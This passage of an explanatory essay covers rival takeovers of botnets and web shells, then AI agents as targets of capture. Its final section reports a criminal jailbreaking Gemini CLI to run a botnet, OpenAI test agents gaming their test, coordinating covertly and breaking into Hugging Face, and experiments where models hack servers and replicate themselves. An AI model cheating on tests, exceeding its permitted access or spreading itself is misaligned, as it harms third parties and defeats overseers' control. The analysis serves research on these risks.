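Conficker's creators made surprisingly little use of the botnet. After much public alarm about 1 April 2009, infected computers received only a small update. Prince (2010) recounts in *Conficker* that the creators then briefly tried to use the botnet to sell fake antivirus software and went quiet for months. By April 2010, Mikko Hypponen of F-Secure was calling it a "headless botnet".

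Trend Micro's Jon Clay later said malware writers of that period mainly wanted to be known for infecting millions of computers, according to CyberScoop (2017). The fake antivirus scheme suggests Conficker's creators also wanted money. They may have decided the botnet was too dangerous to use because so many investigators were watching it, but nobody outside the group knows.

The malware lasted much longer than their interest in it. The main counts are:

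- more than seven million infected systems in late October 2009, in Senki's *Conficker Working Group*, which covers the first three versions;
- nearly a million machines six years after defenders began sinkholing it, according to Asghari and colleagues;
- more than 600,000 addresses about seven years after the worm appeared, in Graham Cluley's *Seven years on, the Conficker worm is not dead… but dominating*;
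- 2,564,618 infections during 2017, according to Trend Micro.

The last figure is one security company's total for a year, which can count the same computer more than once, so it doesn't mean that Conficker had started growing again. The other figures come from defenders' monitoring and are easier to compare, although some are counts of machines and others are counts of addresses.

If the first and third figures are comparable, the number of Conficker infections halved about every 20 months. At that rate, fewer than 10,000 would be left at the end of 2026. The real number could easily be higher, because the owners of computers still infected after seven years were presumably the least likely to repair or replace them. None of these counts is newer than 2017, so any estimate of the present size is a guess.

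No outsider is known to have commanded Conficker, though it once had about 70 times as many infections as the PlugX worm had daily addresses. It was far more valuable to a thief, so a lack of interest can't easily explain the difference. The signature check is the better explanation, and it kept protecting the botnet long after the creators stopped using it.

### Web shells with a hidden second owner

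A web shell is a small program that an intruder leaves on a hacked website to return and control the server through an ordinary browser. It doesn't spread by itself. Many intruders download a web shell that somebody else wrote, and some authors hide a backdoor in theirs that lets them use every copy, giving them access to websites that other intruders hacked.

In *No Honor Among Thieves* (2016), Starov, Dahse and colleagues collected 1,449 web shells from hacking sites and other researchers' archives, of which 607 were distinct. They examined 481 for hidden entrances. Of these, 250 had access control, such as a password, and 77 of the 250 had a way around it. In most of the 77, a visitor's request could overwrite the stored password before the shell checked it. Every copy of c99, one of the most popular shells, had this weakness, and other developers had borrowed its code, perhaps without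 noticing the weakness.

To use a hidden entrance, a shell's author has to know where the shell is installed. Some shells loaded a picture or script from the author's website each time an intruder opened them. The intruder's browser normally included the shell's address in the request, which revealed the hacked site to the author. Other shells had the hacked server contact the author directly.

Starov and colleagues built a honeypot to see whether anyone acted on these reports. They registered four domains, with names suggesting sport, hacking, shopping and banking, and removed the password checks from 541 shells. One computer hosted a shell at an unpublished address, and another, acting as the intruder, opened it in a browser. The first computer removed the shell about 30 seconds later. The team repeated this for every shell three times a day for eight weeks, starting on 24 May 2015.

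Anyone who later requested one of those unpublished pages must have learned of it, directly or indirectly, from the shell. The team recorded 690 such requests from 71 addresses in 17 countries, involving only 30 of the 541 shells.

The shells were gone, so the experiment couldn't show what the visitors would have done with them. Some visitors may also have been harmless, because about 29% of the shells made the browser contact outside websites, including those of advertising and traffic-measurement companies, which sometimes revisit pages automatically. But people do look for other intruders' shells. A website designer who had set up three fake ones gave the team six months of records, which show tens of attempts a day by people who had found them through search engines.

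### Buying the hidden owner's place

Web shell developers also lose interest, and their domains expire while other people still use the shells. Starov and colleagues found 11 such domains for sale and registered eight. In about three months they received 7,461 requests connected with 311 hacked servers, including those of a hospital in Peru and a college in Morocco. They returned an error message to every request and informed the victims.

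What a domain's new owner can do depends on what the shell loads from it. If the shell loads a script, the new owner can take over the server by supplying a script that operates the shell through the intruder's browser. If the shell loads only a picture, the new owner learns where the shell is but still has to get into it. This would be easy for many shells, since most of the access controls that Starov and colleagues examined were switched off by default.

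In 2025 the security company watchTowr repeated the idea on a larger scale. watchTowr's *Backdooring Your Backdoors* describes how its researchers collected as many shells as they could, searched the code for unregistered domains, and bought more than 40 for about $20 each. Over 4,000 hacked systems connected to those domains, including the website of Nigeria's Federal High Court, government sites in China and Bangladesh, and universities in several Asian countries.

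The average cost of about 20 cents per system is misleading because more than 3,900 of the systems had the same tool, which contacted a single $20 domain. The other domains together cost nearly $800 and accounted for perhaps a hundred systems.

watchTowr writes that it had the theoretical power to take control of the hacked systems. That is doubtful for most of them. The tool behind the 3,900 sites loaded only a picture, and newer browsers reveal just the name of the website, not the exact page. A buyer would therefore have known that a site had a shell somewhere but might have had to find the page and get past a password. Some of the other shells gave away much more. One sent its exact location and its password to a domain that watchTowr now owned, so the intruder's attempt to keep others out had been useless.

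Both teams also received reports from shells running on people's own computers, where intruders or researchers were apparently testing them. Starov and colleagues point out that the owner of the domain such a shell reports to could use the shell to break into a machine otherwise unreachable from the internet. Some users in watchTowr's records seemed to be modifying the function that reported them while it continued to send data to watchTowr.

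### How often criminals do this

Andromeda is the only one of these cases in which an outsider is known to have used an abandoned address to harm people whose machines someone else had infected. The demonstrations by Sekoia, Starov and colleagues, and watchTowr are good evidence that such attacks are possible and cheap. Tens of thousands of machines were still contacting the addresses, the addresses were for sale, and PlugX would have accepted commands from whoever bought its address.

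These experiments can't show how often criminals take such opportunities, because researchers can register only domains that nobody else holds, so any that criminals had already bought would be missing from the results. watchTowr found that an owner it sceptically called an "advertising agency" was still renewing the domain built into r57, another popular shell, and implied that this owner knew how the domain could be used.

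The honeypot better indicates how often strangers respond, although it covers shells in general, not just those with expired domains. Around 158 of the 541 shells were revealed to an outside website through the browser, and strangers looked for 30 of these over eight weeks, or at most about one in five. It is impossible to tell how many of the visitors were the shells' authors and how many had acquired the authors' domains.

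In Dark Reading's *Russia-Linked Turla APT Sneakily Co-Opts Ancient Andromeda USB Infections*, Mandiant's Tyler McLellan said he had seen groups re-register one another's domains before, but never to deliver malware to the other group's victims. This suggests such captures were rare, at least up to early 2023. In 2026, Jones referred to "legacy criminal botnets" in the plural but gave no second example.

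Someone who takes over abandoned control addresses could also go unnoticed if they are careful. Mandiant caught the Andromeda operation because the new owner installed recognisable tools on a computer that Mandiant could observe. If the owner had only recorded which organisations were infected, or sold that list, the victims' computers might have shown no sign of the takeover.

On the other hand, an address that around 100,000 machines contacted each day was available for $7, which suggests that few criminals were searching for abandoned malware. Criminals may have found it easier, as with Sality, to buy access to hacked machines, a trade that Dark Reading describes as common. Buyers can also choose victims in a particular country or company, rather than taking whichever machines still contact an old address.

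Researchers who acquire these domains have to keep paying for them. At the time of Starov and colleagues' study, the domain that the most shells contacted belonged to a company that fills unused websites with advertisements. It later expired, and watchTowr bought it. Two of the eight domains that Starov and colleagues had registered also appear to match names on watchTowr's list, though the study partly concealed their names. If so, those registrations had lapsed, and anyone could have bought the domains before watchTowr did. watchTowr gave its domains to the Shadowserver Foundation to keep them from lapsing again.

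## Spies and extortionists who took over working rivals

The criminals behind Andromeda had abandoned its old domains before a buyer, suspected to be Turla, registered them. Turla has also broken into the systems of groups that were still active, and some criminals have broken into those of their competitors. An active operator can change keys, move servers and shut an intruder out, but has to notice the intruder first.

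### Iranian malware with a second user

In November 2017 and January 2018, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned about Neuron and Nautilus, two pieces of spying malware that Turla was using. NCSC's *Advisory* (2019), produced with the US National Security Agency, added that both were very likely Iranian. Someone using an address linked to Iranian spies had apparently installed the malware on some victims' machines, and Turla later connected to the same copies.

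Nobody could give orders to these copies without the right cryptographic keys, so Turla must have had them. Turla had infected computers that an Iranian group used to run its operations, so it could have taken the keys from there however strong the cryptography was. It copied files from those computers to its own servers, including lists of current victims, passwords for the group's servers, the code needed to build new copies of Neuron, and a record of what the operators typed.

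Turla first tried the tools on computers it already controlled and then installed them on new victims' computers. It also logged in to the control panels of another Iranian program, Poison Frog, and told infected computers to download Turla's own malware.

Turla also scanned more than 3,500 addresses in at least 35 countries for a web shell that the Iranians had left on hacked servers. NCSC takes this to mean that Turla didn't know where all the shells were. It also judges that the Iranians were "almost certainly not aware" of what Turla was doing. The scanning supports that judgment, since a willing partner could have told Turla where to look. According to SecurityWeek, Symantec also thought a hostile takeover was likely.

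Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hackers Exploit Rival Attackers' Infrastructure for Espionage* dates Turla's access to 2017, and CISA's *NSA and NCSC Release Joint Advisory on Turla Group Activity* (2019), a notice from the US cybersecurity agency, described it as ongoing that October. The access may have lasted about two years, though neither source shows that it was continuous. CISA, citing Symantec, identifies the Iranian group as APT34, but the British advisory connects only Poison Frog to APT34.

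### Two years inside Storm-0156

Turla's access to Storm-0156, a spying group based in Pakistan, is better documented. Microsoft's *Frequent freeloader part I* (2024), which calls Turla "Secret Blizzard", dates the first break-ins to November 2022. Black Lotus Labs (2024), the research arm of the network company Lumen, dates them to December 2022 and still saw contact between the two groups' servers in November 2024.

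Black Lotus Labs says Turla got into 33 of Storm-0156's control servers. Its lists have 33 entries, but two addresses appear twice, so the number of different servers seems to be 31. Turla communicated with one of them for almost 22 months.

Turla also got into the computers of Storm-0156's operators. On the morning of 4 May 2023, someone at a Pakistani IP address was logged in for four and a half hours to a server that controlled infected machines. For nearly two of those hours, the same address was also connected to a Turla server that otherwise communicated with hacked machines. The most likely explanation is that the operator's computer was infected. From there, Turla could have collected passwords, malware and documents that Storm-0156 had already stolen from others.

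Neither company reports any sign that Storm-0156 noticed the intrusion. Black Lotus Labs thinks hackers' computers are unusually easy to spy on. Hackers avoid modern security software because it can reveal their unpublished tools to its maker, and they routinely delete the logs that might show an intruder. Turla also used file names similar to Storm-0156's for some of its malware and started that malware through the same Windows program.

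The two companies' records show Turla using the access differently in two countries:

- In Afghanistan, it used Storm-0156's malware to install its own on government devices, including some in the foreign ministry and the intelligence directorate. Three of the Afghan networks contacted Turla's servers for only a week. Three others did so for months and sent a lot of data.
- In India, it mostly stayed on the servers where Storm-0156 kept stolen military and defence files. Microsoft saw Turla install its own malware through Storm-0156's on just one Indian desktop, and Black Lotus Labs saw no such case.

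Microsoft suggests the difference could reflect Russian politics, a division of work inside Russia's security service, or a gap in what Microsoft can see. Reading files that Storm-0156 had already collected on a server was also safer, because it put nothing new on the Indian machines.

Microsoft doesn't know how Turla first got in. Someone might have sold it a password, but Storm-0156's operators probably wouldn't have agreed to let Turla infect their computers.

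### Amadey, which Turla may have paid for

Turla has also used the criminal botnet Amadey and another group's backdoor to put its own malware on devices in Ukraine. It began using other groups' tools and servers there in January 2024, according to Microsoft's *Cyberattacker techniques, tools, and infrastructure*.

Turla may have broken into an Amadey control panel, or it may have paid to use some of the bots, since Amadey's seller offers the malware to other criminals as a service. If Turla paid, Amadey's operator never lost control and may not have known or cared who the customer was. The infected computers would have received Turla's malware either way, so evidence from those computers alone may not show which happened.

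Microsoft says Turla used the tools or servers of at least six other groups in seven years. Black Lotus Labs calls Storm-0156 only the fourth recorded case of Turla embedding itself in another group's operations. The lower figure may leave out cases like Amadey, where Turla might have been a customer.

### ShinyHunters and cl0p

ShinyHunters and cl0p are criminal groups that steal companies' data and threaten to publish it unless they are paid. Each has run a leak site on Tor to name victims and release files. *ShinyHunters Claim Hack of Rival Ransomware Gang Clop* (Palmer, 2026) reports that on 18 September 2026 a message appeared on cl0p's site announcing that ShinyHunters had hacked it, with a picture of a Pokémon and a link to ShinyHunters' own site.

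The next day the site read "Domain Seized By ShinyHunters", much like the notices police leave on websites they seize. *Cybercrime feud erupts on dark web as notorious group claims hijack of rival's website* (Vicens and Satter, 2026) reports that Reuters could not reach the site on 20 September. ShinyHunters told Reuters that it had found a flaw in cl0p's software and used it to gain wide control of cl0p's systems.

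*Hackers just hacked the hackers*, a newsletter by BagheeraAltered (2026), passes on a more specific claim that the flaw was in Grav, the program cl0p used to publish its leak site, and that it let strangers upload files without logging in. Such a flaw would be enough to explain the defacement, but it doesn't establish that ShinyHunters reached anything else, because cl0p could have kept its stolen data and attack tools on other machines.

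ShinyHunters also claimed to have private keys and login records, including IP addresses that could identify cl0p's members. If the keys included the one for the leak site, they could matter more than the defacement. A Tor site's address is derived from its key, so anyone with a copy can run a site at the same address. Cl0p could not revoke the key, so it would have to move to a new address and persuade people that the new site was genuine.

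Two security experts told Reuters that the clash looked real. One of them, Joe Roosen of SpyCloud, said he had never seen one cybercrime group confront another so openly. Earlier, in autumn 2025, Unit 42 had found what appeared to be a defacement message on the leak site of Scattered LAPSUS$ Hunters, a group linked to ShinyHunters.

The feud was apparently about a previously unknown flaw in Oracle's business software. Cl0p used it in 2025 to steal data from more than 100 companies, by a Google analyst's estimate. ShinyHunters says that it found the flaw first and that cl0p later threatened to name several of its members. Reuters could not verify this account, and cl0p did not answer its questions.

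ShinyHunters then tried to extort cl0p as it would any other victim. *Clop Ransomware Responds to ShinyHunters Amid Eight-Figure Demands* (Waqas, 2026) reports that ShinyHunters demanded an eight-figure payment, interest and a public apology. In a Japanese report, 三村 (2026) says the groups were still trading messages on their sites on 22 September, while the theft of the keys and server logs remained unconfirmed. If cl0p was posting on its own site again four days after the attack, ShinyHunters had not kept exclusive control of the site.

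### ShinyHunters loses members and its site

Within weeks, police had infiltrated ShinyHunters in turn. ThreatRoundup's *Cyble Sorts the Real ShinyHunters From the Copycats* (2026), which summarises research by the security company Cyble, says a member known as Rey was in custody in Jordan by 28 September and police were operating his access to the group. Greig (2026), in *Alleged ShinyHunters member reportedly detained in Jordan, assisting law enforcement*, cites reports that Rey was helping the FBI find other members. Dutch police arrested another suspect, according to ABC News' *Dutch police arrest a suspected ShinyHunters member; court orders 90-day detention* (2026).

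The group's leak site went offline in mid-October. None of these accounts connects the arrests to cl0p's alleged threat to name members. A journalist had publicly identified Rey the previous November.

Other people then began using ShinyHunters' name. One channel posed as Rey while reporting his detention, and mostly advertised data from old breaches as if it were new. On 23 November another leak site appeared. Two days later, *ShinyHunters Return Claim Surfaces on New Leak Site* (Ofonagoro, 2026) still described the group's return as unverified.

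Cyble has since judged that the operation behind the new site is the real ShinyHunters. Its evidence includes a forum account from 2020 and messages signed with two of the group's keys from that year. The impostors had used other keys and recirculated the key from the old leak site, which the returning group considers compromised.

This is good evidence against the impostors, although police or a former member might also have the 2020 keys. Impersonating ShinyHunters has been easier than taking over cl0p's servers, because an impostor only needs an audience that doesn't check signatures.

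### Emotet's replaced files

An outsider can also damage an operation without taking over any part of it. Emotet was a botnet that spread through spam email, and its operators stored much of the malware for new victims on websites they had hacked. In July 2020 an unknown person began replacing those files with harmless animated images, so people who followed a link in an Emotet email might download an image instead of malware.

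Emotet's operators had used the same password for the web shells on many of the hacked sites, so anyone who learned it could replace the files there. Researchers tracking Emotet estimated that the replacements affected about a quarter of its downloads at one point.

The saboteur could prevent some new infections, but Emotet's existing bots took their orders from separate servers, and the saboteur is not known to have commanded any of them or cut them off from their operators. The operators kept their botnet until police in several countries seized its servers in January 2021.

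Similarly, ShinyHunters is confirmed to have interfered with the site where cl0p published its threats, but no independent evidence shows that it could direct cl0p's attacks.

### Staying hidden or announcing the theft

Turla had good reasons to leave Storm-0156 in place. The Pakistani group saved Turla work by continuing to break into Afghan and Indian networks, pay for servers and collect documents. Anyone investigating a hacked ministry might also find Storm-0156's malware and blame Pakistan. The two groups could share victims with little conflict because they were copying documents, not competing for processor time as cryptocurrency miners do.

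The arrangement has drawbacks for the hidden group. Microsoft points out that the first group chose the victims, who may not be the ones the hidden group wants. If the first group is careless, its malware may also trigger a security alert that exposes both. And Turla could not stop Storm-0156 from abandoning a server or cleaning up a machine that Turla still needed.

ShinyHunters, by contrast, had to tell cl0p about the break-in to extort it. Making the break-in public added pressure, because an extortion group depends on people believing its threats and its promises to delete data. A company is less likely to pay for deletion if a rival gang may already have a copy.

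The Next Web's *Klue says the hackers who stole its customer data are deleting it* reports that a group called Icarus told the company Klue that it was deleting data taken from Klue's customers. Icarus also said a second group had obtained the data, reportedly through a mistake by Icarus's operator. The second group was itself demanding payment from the customers.

By announcing the break-in, ShinyHunters also gave cl0p a reason to repair the flaw and replace its keys. If the group had kept quiet, it might have been able to read cl0p's records for months, but it would have had no public victory and no ransom. A thief who wants the machines' full output has a different reason to expel the first operator, as the cryptocurrency miners did.

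### More than one party in control

For about two years, Storm-0156 and Turla could both give orders to some of the same computers. Storm-0156 could have shut Turla out if it had known Turla was there, but Turla couldn't shut out Storm-0156 without giving itself away. There is no single answer to who owned those computers, so it is more useful to ask who could command them, who could lock others out, and who knew about the others.

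The same applies to some of the earlier cases. A botnet that appears to have stayed with its operator may have had another party inside it all along. The FBI was inside the Qakbot administrators' computers before it removed their botnet, and Dort's alleged account on the Badbox 2.0 panel would have made him an extra operator there.

Intruders other than governments can also keep hidden access for a long time. In *INSIDE THE MACHINE*, cyberwarrior76 recounts how the security researcher Vangelis Stykas got into the control servers of a North Korean hacking operation in about October 2024. He kept his access, apparently without interruption, until he presented his findings in August 2026. By then he had about five terabytes of data and had identified 1,640 affected companies. Stykas watched the operation without taking it over, but a rival with the same access might have been able to do more.

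It is hard to estimate from these cases how common hidden sharing is, because successful intruders leave little evidence. Black Lotus Labs noticed Turla partly because 11 of Storm-0156's servers were communicating with three machines rented from a hosting company that Storm-0156 had not been seen using. If Turla had chosen a company that Storm-0156 was known to use, the connection might have looked like Storm-0156's own traffic.

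## AI agents and AI servers as targets of capture

The malware in the earlier cases followed fixed instructions, so people had to choose its targets, replace its servers and fix its weaknesses. An AI agent, a language model with tools that let it run commands and work through many steps, can do some of this itself. That might make it harder to take over, or more likely to keep running without an operator. Three incidents from 2026 provide some evidence, as do laboratory tests of whether agents can copy themselves to other machines.

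### A botnet run with Google's Gemini

In March and April 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal known as bandcampro used Gemini CLI, a Google program that lets an AI model run commands on a computer, to set up and operate a botnet of eight computers in a dental clinic. He gave orders in ordinary language and the agent carried them out (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Russian hacker turns Gemini CLI into a hacking agent, creates small-scale botnet*). Trend Micro obtained 200 logs of his sessions and counted 59 improvements that the agent suggested unprompted.

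The agent once rebuilt the botnet's control infrastructure in six minutes, according to Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* (2026). Trend Micro warns that takedowns lose much of their effect if criminals can rebuild faster than defenders respond. This worry is reasonable, though the agent had only eight computers to move to a new server, which is much easier than moving hundreds of thousands.

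The clinic owned the computers, Google owned the model and bandcampro gave the orders, so all of the software always had an owner. Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* reports that he also relied on stolen access keys, the codes customers use to reach paid online services. Cancelling the keys could have stopped the agent until he found more, but it would not have freed the clinic's computers.

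In November Google reported what it called the first fully automated AI cyberattack. A group of Russian-speaking hackers ran it, according to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026).

### A mining botnet on AI servers

PoeLLM, which Black Lotus Labs described in October 2026, is ordinary malware that infects the kind of server people use to run AI models. *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (Markovic, 2026) reports that most victims were in the United States and Western Europe and seemed to be running outdated open-source AI software. Hundreds of other victims ran a PDF converter or a tool for software developers. The operator, who probably speaks Italian, used the servers to mine cryptocurrency and search for more victims.

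*A Botnet Used Poetry To Mine Crypto From Over 3,000 Servers* (Kenney, 2026) reports that the botnet had infected 3,400 servers since April. At its peak in June, it had nearly 2,200 servers, with up to 800 active on any one day.

The operator controlled servers that belonged to the victims. The operator could send the bots to a new control server by editing text on a public website, and did so about a dozen times. It is unclear whether the bots check a signature. If they don't, anyone who broke into the operator's account on that website might have been able to take over the botnet.

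*PoeLLM malware has assembled a sweeping botnet* (Kapko, 2026) quotes Ryan English of Black Lotus Labs calling the infected servers "a private army of AI-enabled proxies". The malware could let the operator use the victims' AI models, but English said investigators were still trying to find out whether the operator had done anything beyond mining and scanning. So far, the operator seems to have treated these machines much like any other powerful servers with known flaws. Other miners want them too. *Poems on Pastebin, miners on Ollama* (Rogue Authority, 2026), an analysis written by an AI agent, describes malware that targets AI servers and removes rival miners.

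### The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill in which some tasks were accidentally impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the AI evaluation organisation METR, traces the events that followed.

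The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some found a way to leave messages for one another. About 1,200 eventually used this message board, and many worked together on ways to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test was scored.

OpenAI owned the models and the computers that ran them. The agents also broke into someone else's rented cloud workspace and used it. OpenAI's instructions covered only the test, but on the board the agents took requests and assignments from one another. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to that agent.

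The software therefore always had an owner, but for several days nobody was directing it. Unlike the orphaned Mozi botnet, the agents could run only as long as OpenAI's computers ran them. Early on 12 July, a large share of them stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that the investigators identified as the attack's main coordinators. The investigators think an outside process ended these runs, but don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, and OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted the main model involved.

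Clearing the board had not solved the problem before. OpenAI had wiped an earlier board on 6 July and restarted its experiments the next day, but by the afternoon of 8 July new agents were leaving messages again. After 13 July, another group of agents found the later board and copied methods from it. As when a camera catches Mirai again after a restart, the weakness was still there. But OpenAI itself had started the new agents, so the group relied on it for members as well as computers.

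### The argument for independent AI populations

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (METR, 2024) considers more independent agents that acquire their own resources, copy themselves and avoid shutdown. METR concluded that authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down well-hidden groups of such agents, according to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*. Even so, METR gave lower priority to a specific test threshold for this threat and concentrated on more general abilities, such as adapting to new situations.

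In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench divided self-replication into four parts: obtaining resources, extracting a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), installing them on new computers and staying there. The best model had a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). RepliBench tested these skills separately, but *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) tested the whole copying process. One model succeeded in 70% of attempts when it already had access to the target computer.

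Air and colleagues told agents to hack a server, copy a model and its supporting software onto it, and start the copy. Qwen3.6-27B, a model that anyone can download, succeeded in 16 of the 48 runs in which it did not refuse. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36, but it copied a downloadable Qwen model because it had no access to its own weights. In a separate demonstration, with a single human instruction at the start, Qwen3.6-27B spread from one machine to three more, across four countries, in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

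Such a population would sustain itself only if each copy produced at least one more on average, the same threshold that applies to a worm. At Qwen3.6-27B's success rate, three attempts per copy would be enough. A larger Qwen model did worse at the third machine in a chain, succeeding in 6 of 94 runs, which implies about 16 attempts per copy. The 94 runs exclude 327 refusals, which also end the chain. Including them raises the requirement to about 70 attempts, although someone releasing such an agent deliberately could retrain it not to refuse.

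The conditions were also very favourable. Each server had one easy weakness, no defences and a stored password that opened the rest of the machine, and the researchers told the agent where to find it. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding vulnerable servers with suitable graphics processors. PoeLLM shows that one criminal could find thousands of vulnerable servers, many of them running AI software, but nobody has reported how many had such processors. Newer models would probably be better at hacking, and smaller ones could run on more machines.

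An agent would also need a reason to spread. The UK institute measured a rise in models' ability to replicate from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but saw no spontaneous attempts. In other experiments, models tried to copy themselves when researchers put them under particular pressures, such as telling them they would be replaced. Anthropic and OpenAI have stopped using replication as a threshold for stronger safeguards, but that decision reflects their priorities and isn't evidence that replication can't happen.

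An agent could also escape its intended limits without seeking independence. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* argues that training rewards models for solving problems by whatever means work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more. The Hugging Face attack fits this explanation, since the agents were trying to pass a test. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called it "a major warning shot". I think the attack is a fair warning about losing control of agents, but it is weaker evidence that they could survive away from their owner's computers.

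### Ways an agent might resist capture

Unlike most Mirai variants, an agent that could find its own servers and new victims would not need an operator to supply them. The Gemini logs are good evidence that an agent can do much of the technical work on a tiny scale and under a criminal's direction, but the idea that one could run a large botnet for itself is still conjecture.

There is better evidence that agents can improve their own security. Anyone could post on the OpenAI agents' message board under any name. On 13 July one agent reported that it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered something unintended. Within about an hour, agents were signing messages and checking one another's signatures. By comparison, Kelihos, the first of Levashov's botnets to sign its orders, came nearly four years after Storm.

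By the end of the day, at least 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. But nothing showed that a key belonged to a trustworthy agent, and one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

Private keys would also be harder to protect in a group of agents with no operator. If copies of an agent command one another, at least some of them must keep private keys on machines that a rival could seize, which Sality's operator never had to do. Giving each copy its own key would limit the damage, but only if the others learned of the seizure and stopped trusting that copy. This reasoning follows from how signatures work, but nobody has tested it against a real attempt to capture a group of agents.

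Experiments by Air and colleagues show that an agent can move to a new machine, at least if that machine is an easy target. The drawback of moving by copying is that each machine left behind still holds the agent's model, tools and instructions unless the agent deletes them.

There is much less evidence for bargaining. The investigators found a few trades on the message board, in which one agent offered to run a process for another in return for the same service, but these agents already had similar aims. It is conjecture that an agent could persuade a captor to leave it alone, perhaps by offering to work for them, or that it would repair its own weaknesses to keep rivals out. Such repairs would require little intelligence, though, since the Conficker worm closed the flaw it had used to infect computers.

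An agent might not try to protect itself. Several of the OpenAI agents agreed to experiments that were likely to ruin their chances or end their runs, because the results would help the other agents.

### Ways an agent might be easier to capture

A Conficker bot discarded any unsigned program. A language model, by contrast, receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's messages both as text, and it may act on either. Bandcampro got Gemini to cooperate partly by claiming to be an authorised security tester. Air and colleagues could often get past a model's refusal by describing the hacking as a competition or a safety test. The OpenAI agents accepted assignments for days before any of them could prove who had sent an assignment.

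This is strong evidence that agents follow unauthenticated instructions, but weaker evidence that a rival could turn them against their operator. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one model, and most had the same goal. In a rough, AI-generated classification of 100 agents' reasons for joining, 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent, while 97 mentioned learning about or reaching the scoring system. At least one agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Agents might refuse a rival's orders more often if those orders conflicted with their existing goals.

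Computing costs are a firmer constraint. Mirai could run on a cheap camera, but the smallest models that copied themselves in the Air experiments needed a graphics processor that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $9,000 to $18,000 a year. The larger model needed two processors, which together cost $5 to $8 an hour. An agent without an owner would have to earn that money or steal the computing. If it took over a server, the server's owner would have good reason to investigate, and miners and other criminals would want the same machine. Air and colleagues expect the cost to fall, and say powerful home computers can already run the smaller models.

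An agent that uses a company's model over the internet avoids this expense but depends on the company, which can cut off access. The agent also can't take the model with it unless it steals the weights.

Someone who seizes a machine holding a model's weights can copy the model, give it new instructions or retrain it. Retraining is well established, and Air and colleagues note that it can remove a downloadable model's safety training. Nobody is known to have retrained a captured self-spreading agent, so that step is conjecture. A captor could probably achieve much the same result more easily by replacing the written instructions that each copy carries.

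A rival may have little reason to capture an agent that runs on a free, downloadable model such as Qwen. The valuable thing on the machine would be its processors, and the rival could delete the agent and use them for something else, as cryptocurrency miners delete one another's software. But if the agent ran on a stolen copy of a model that its developer had never released, the agent itself would be worth taking.
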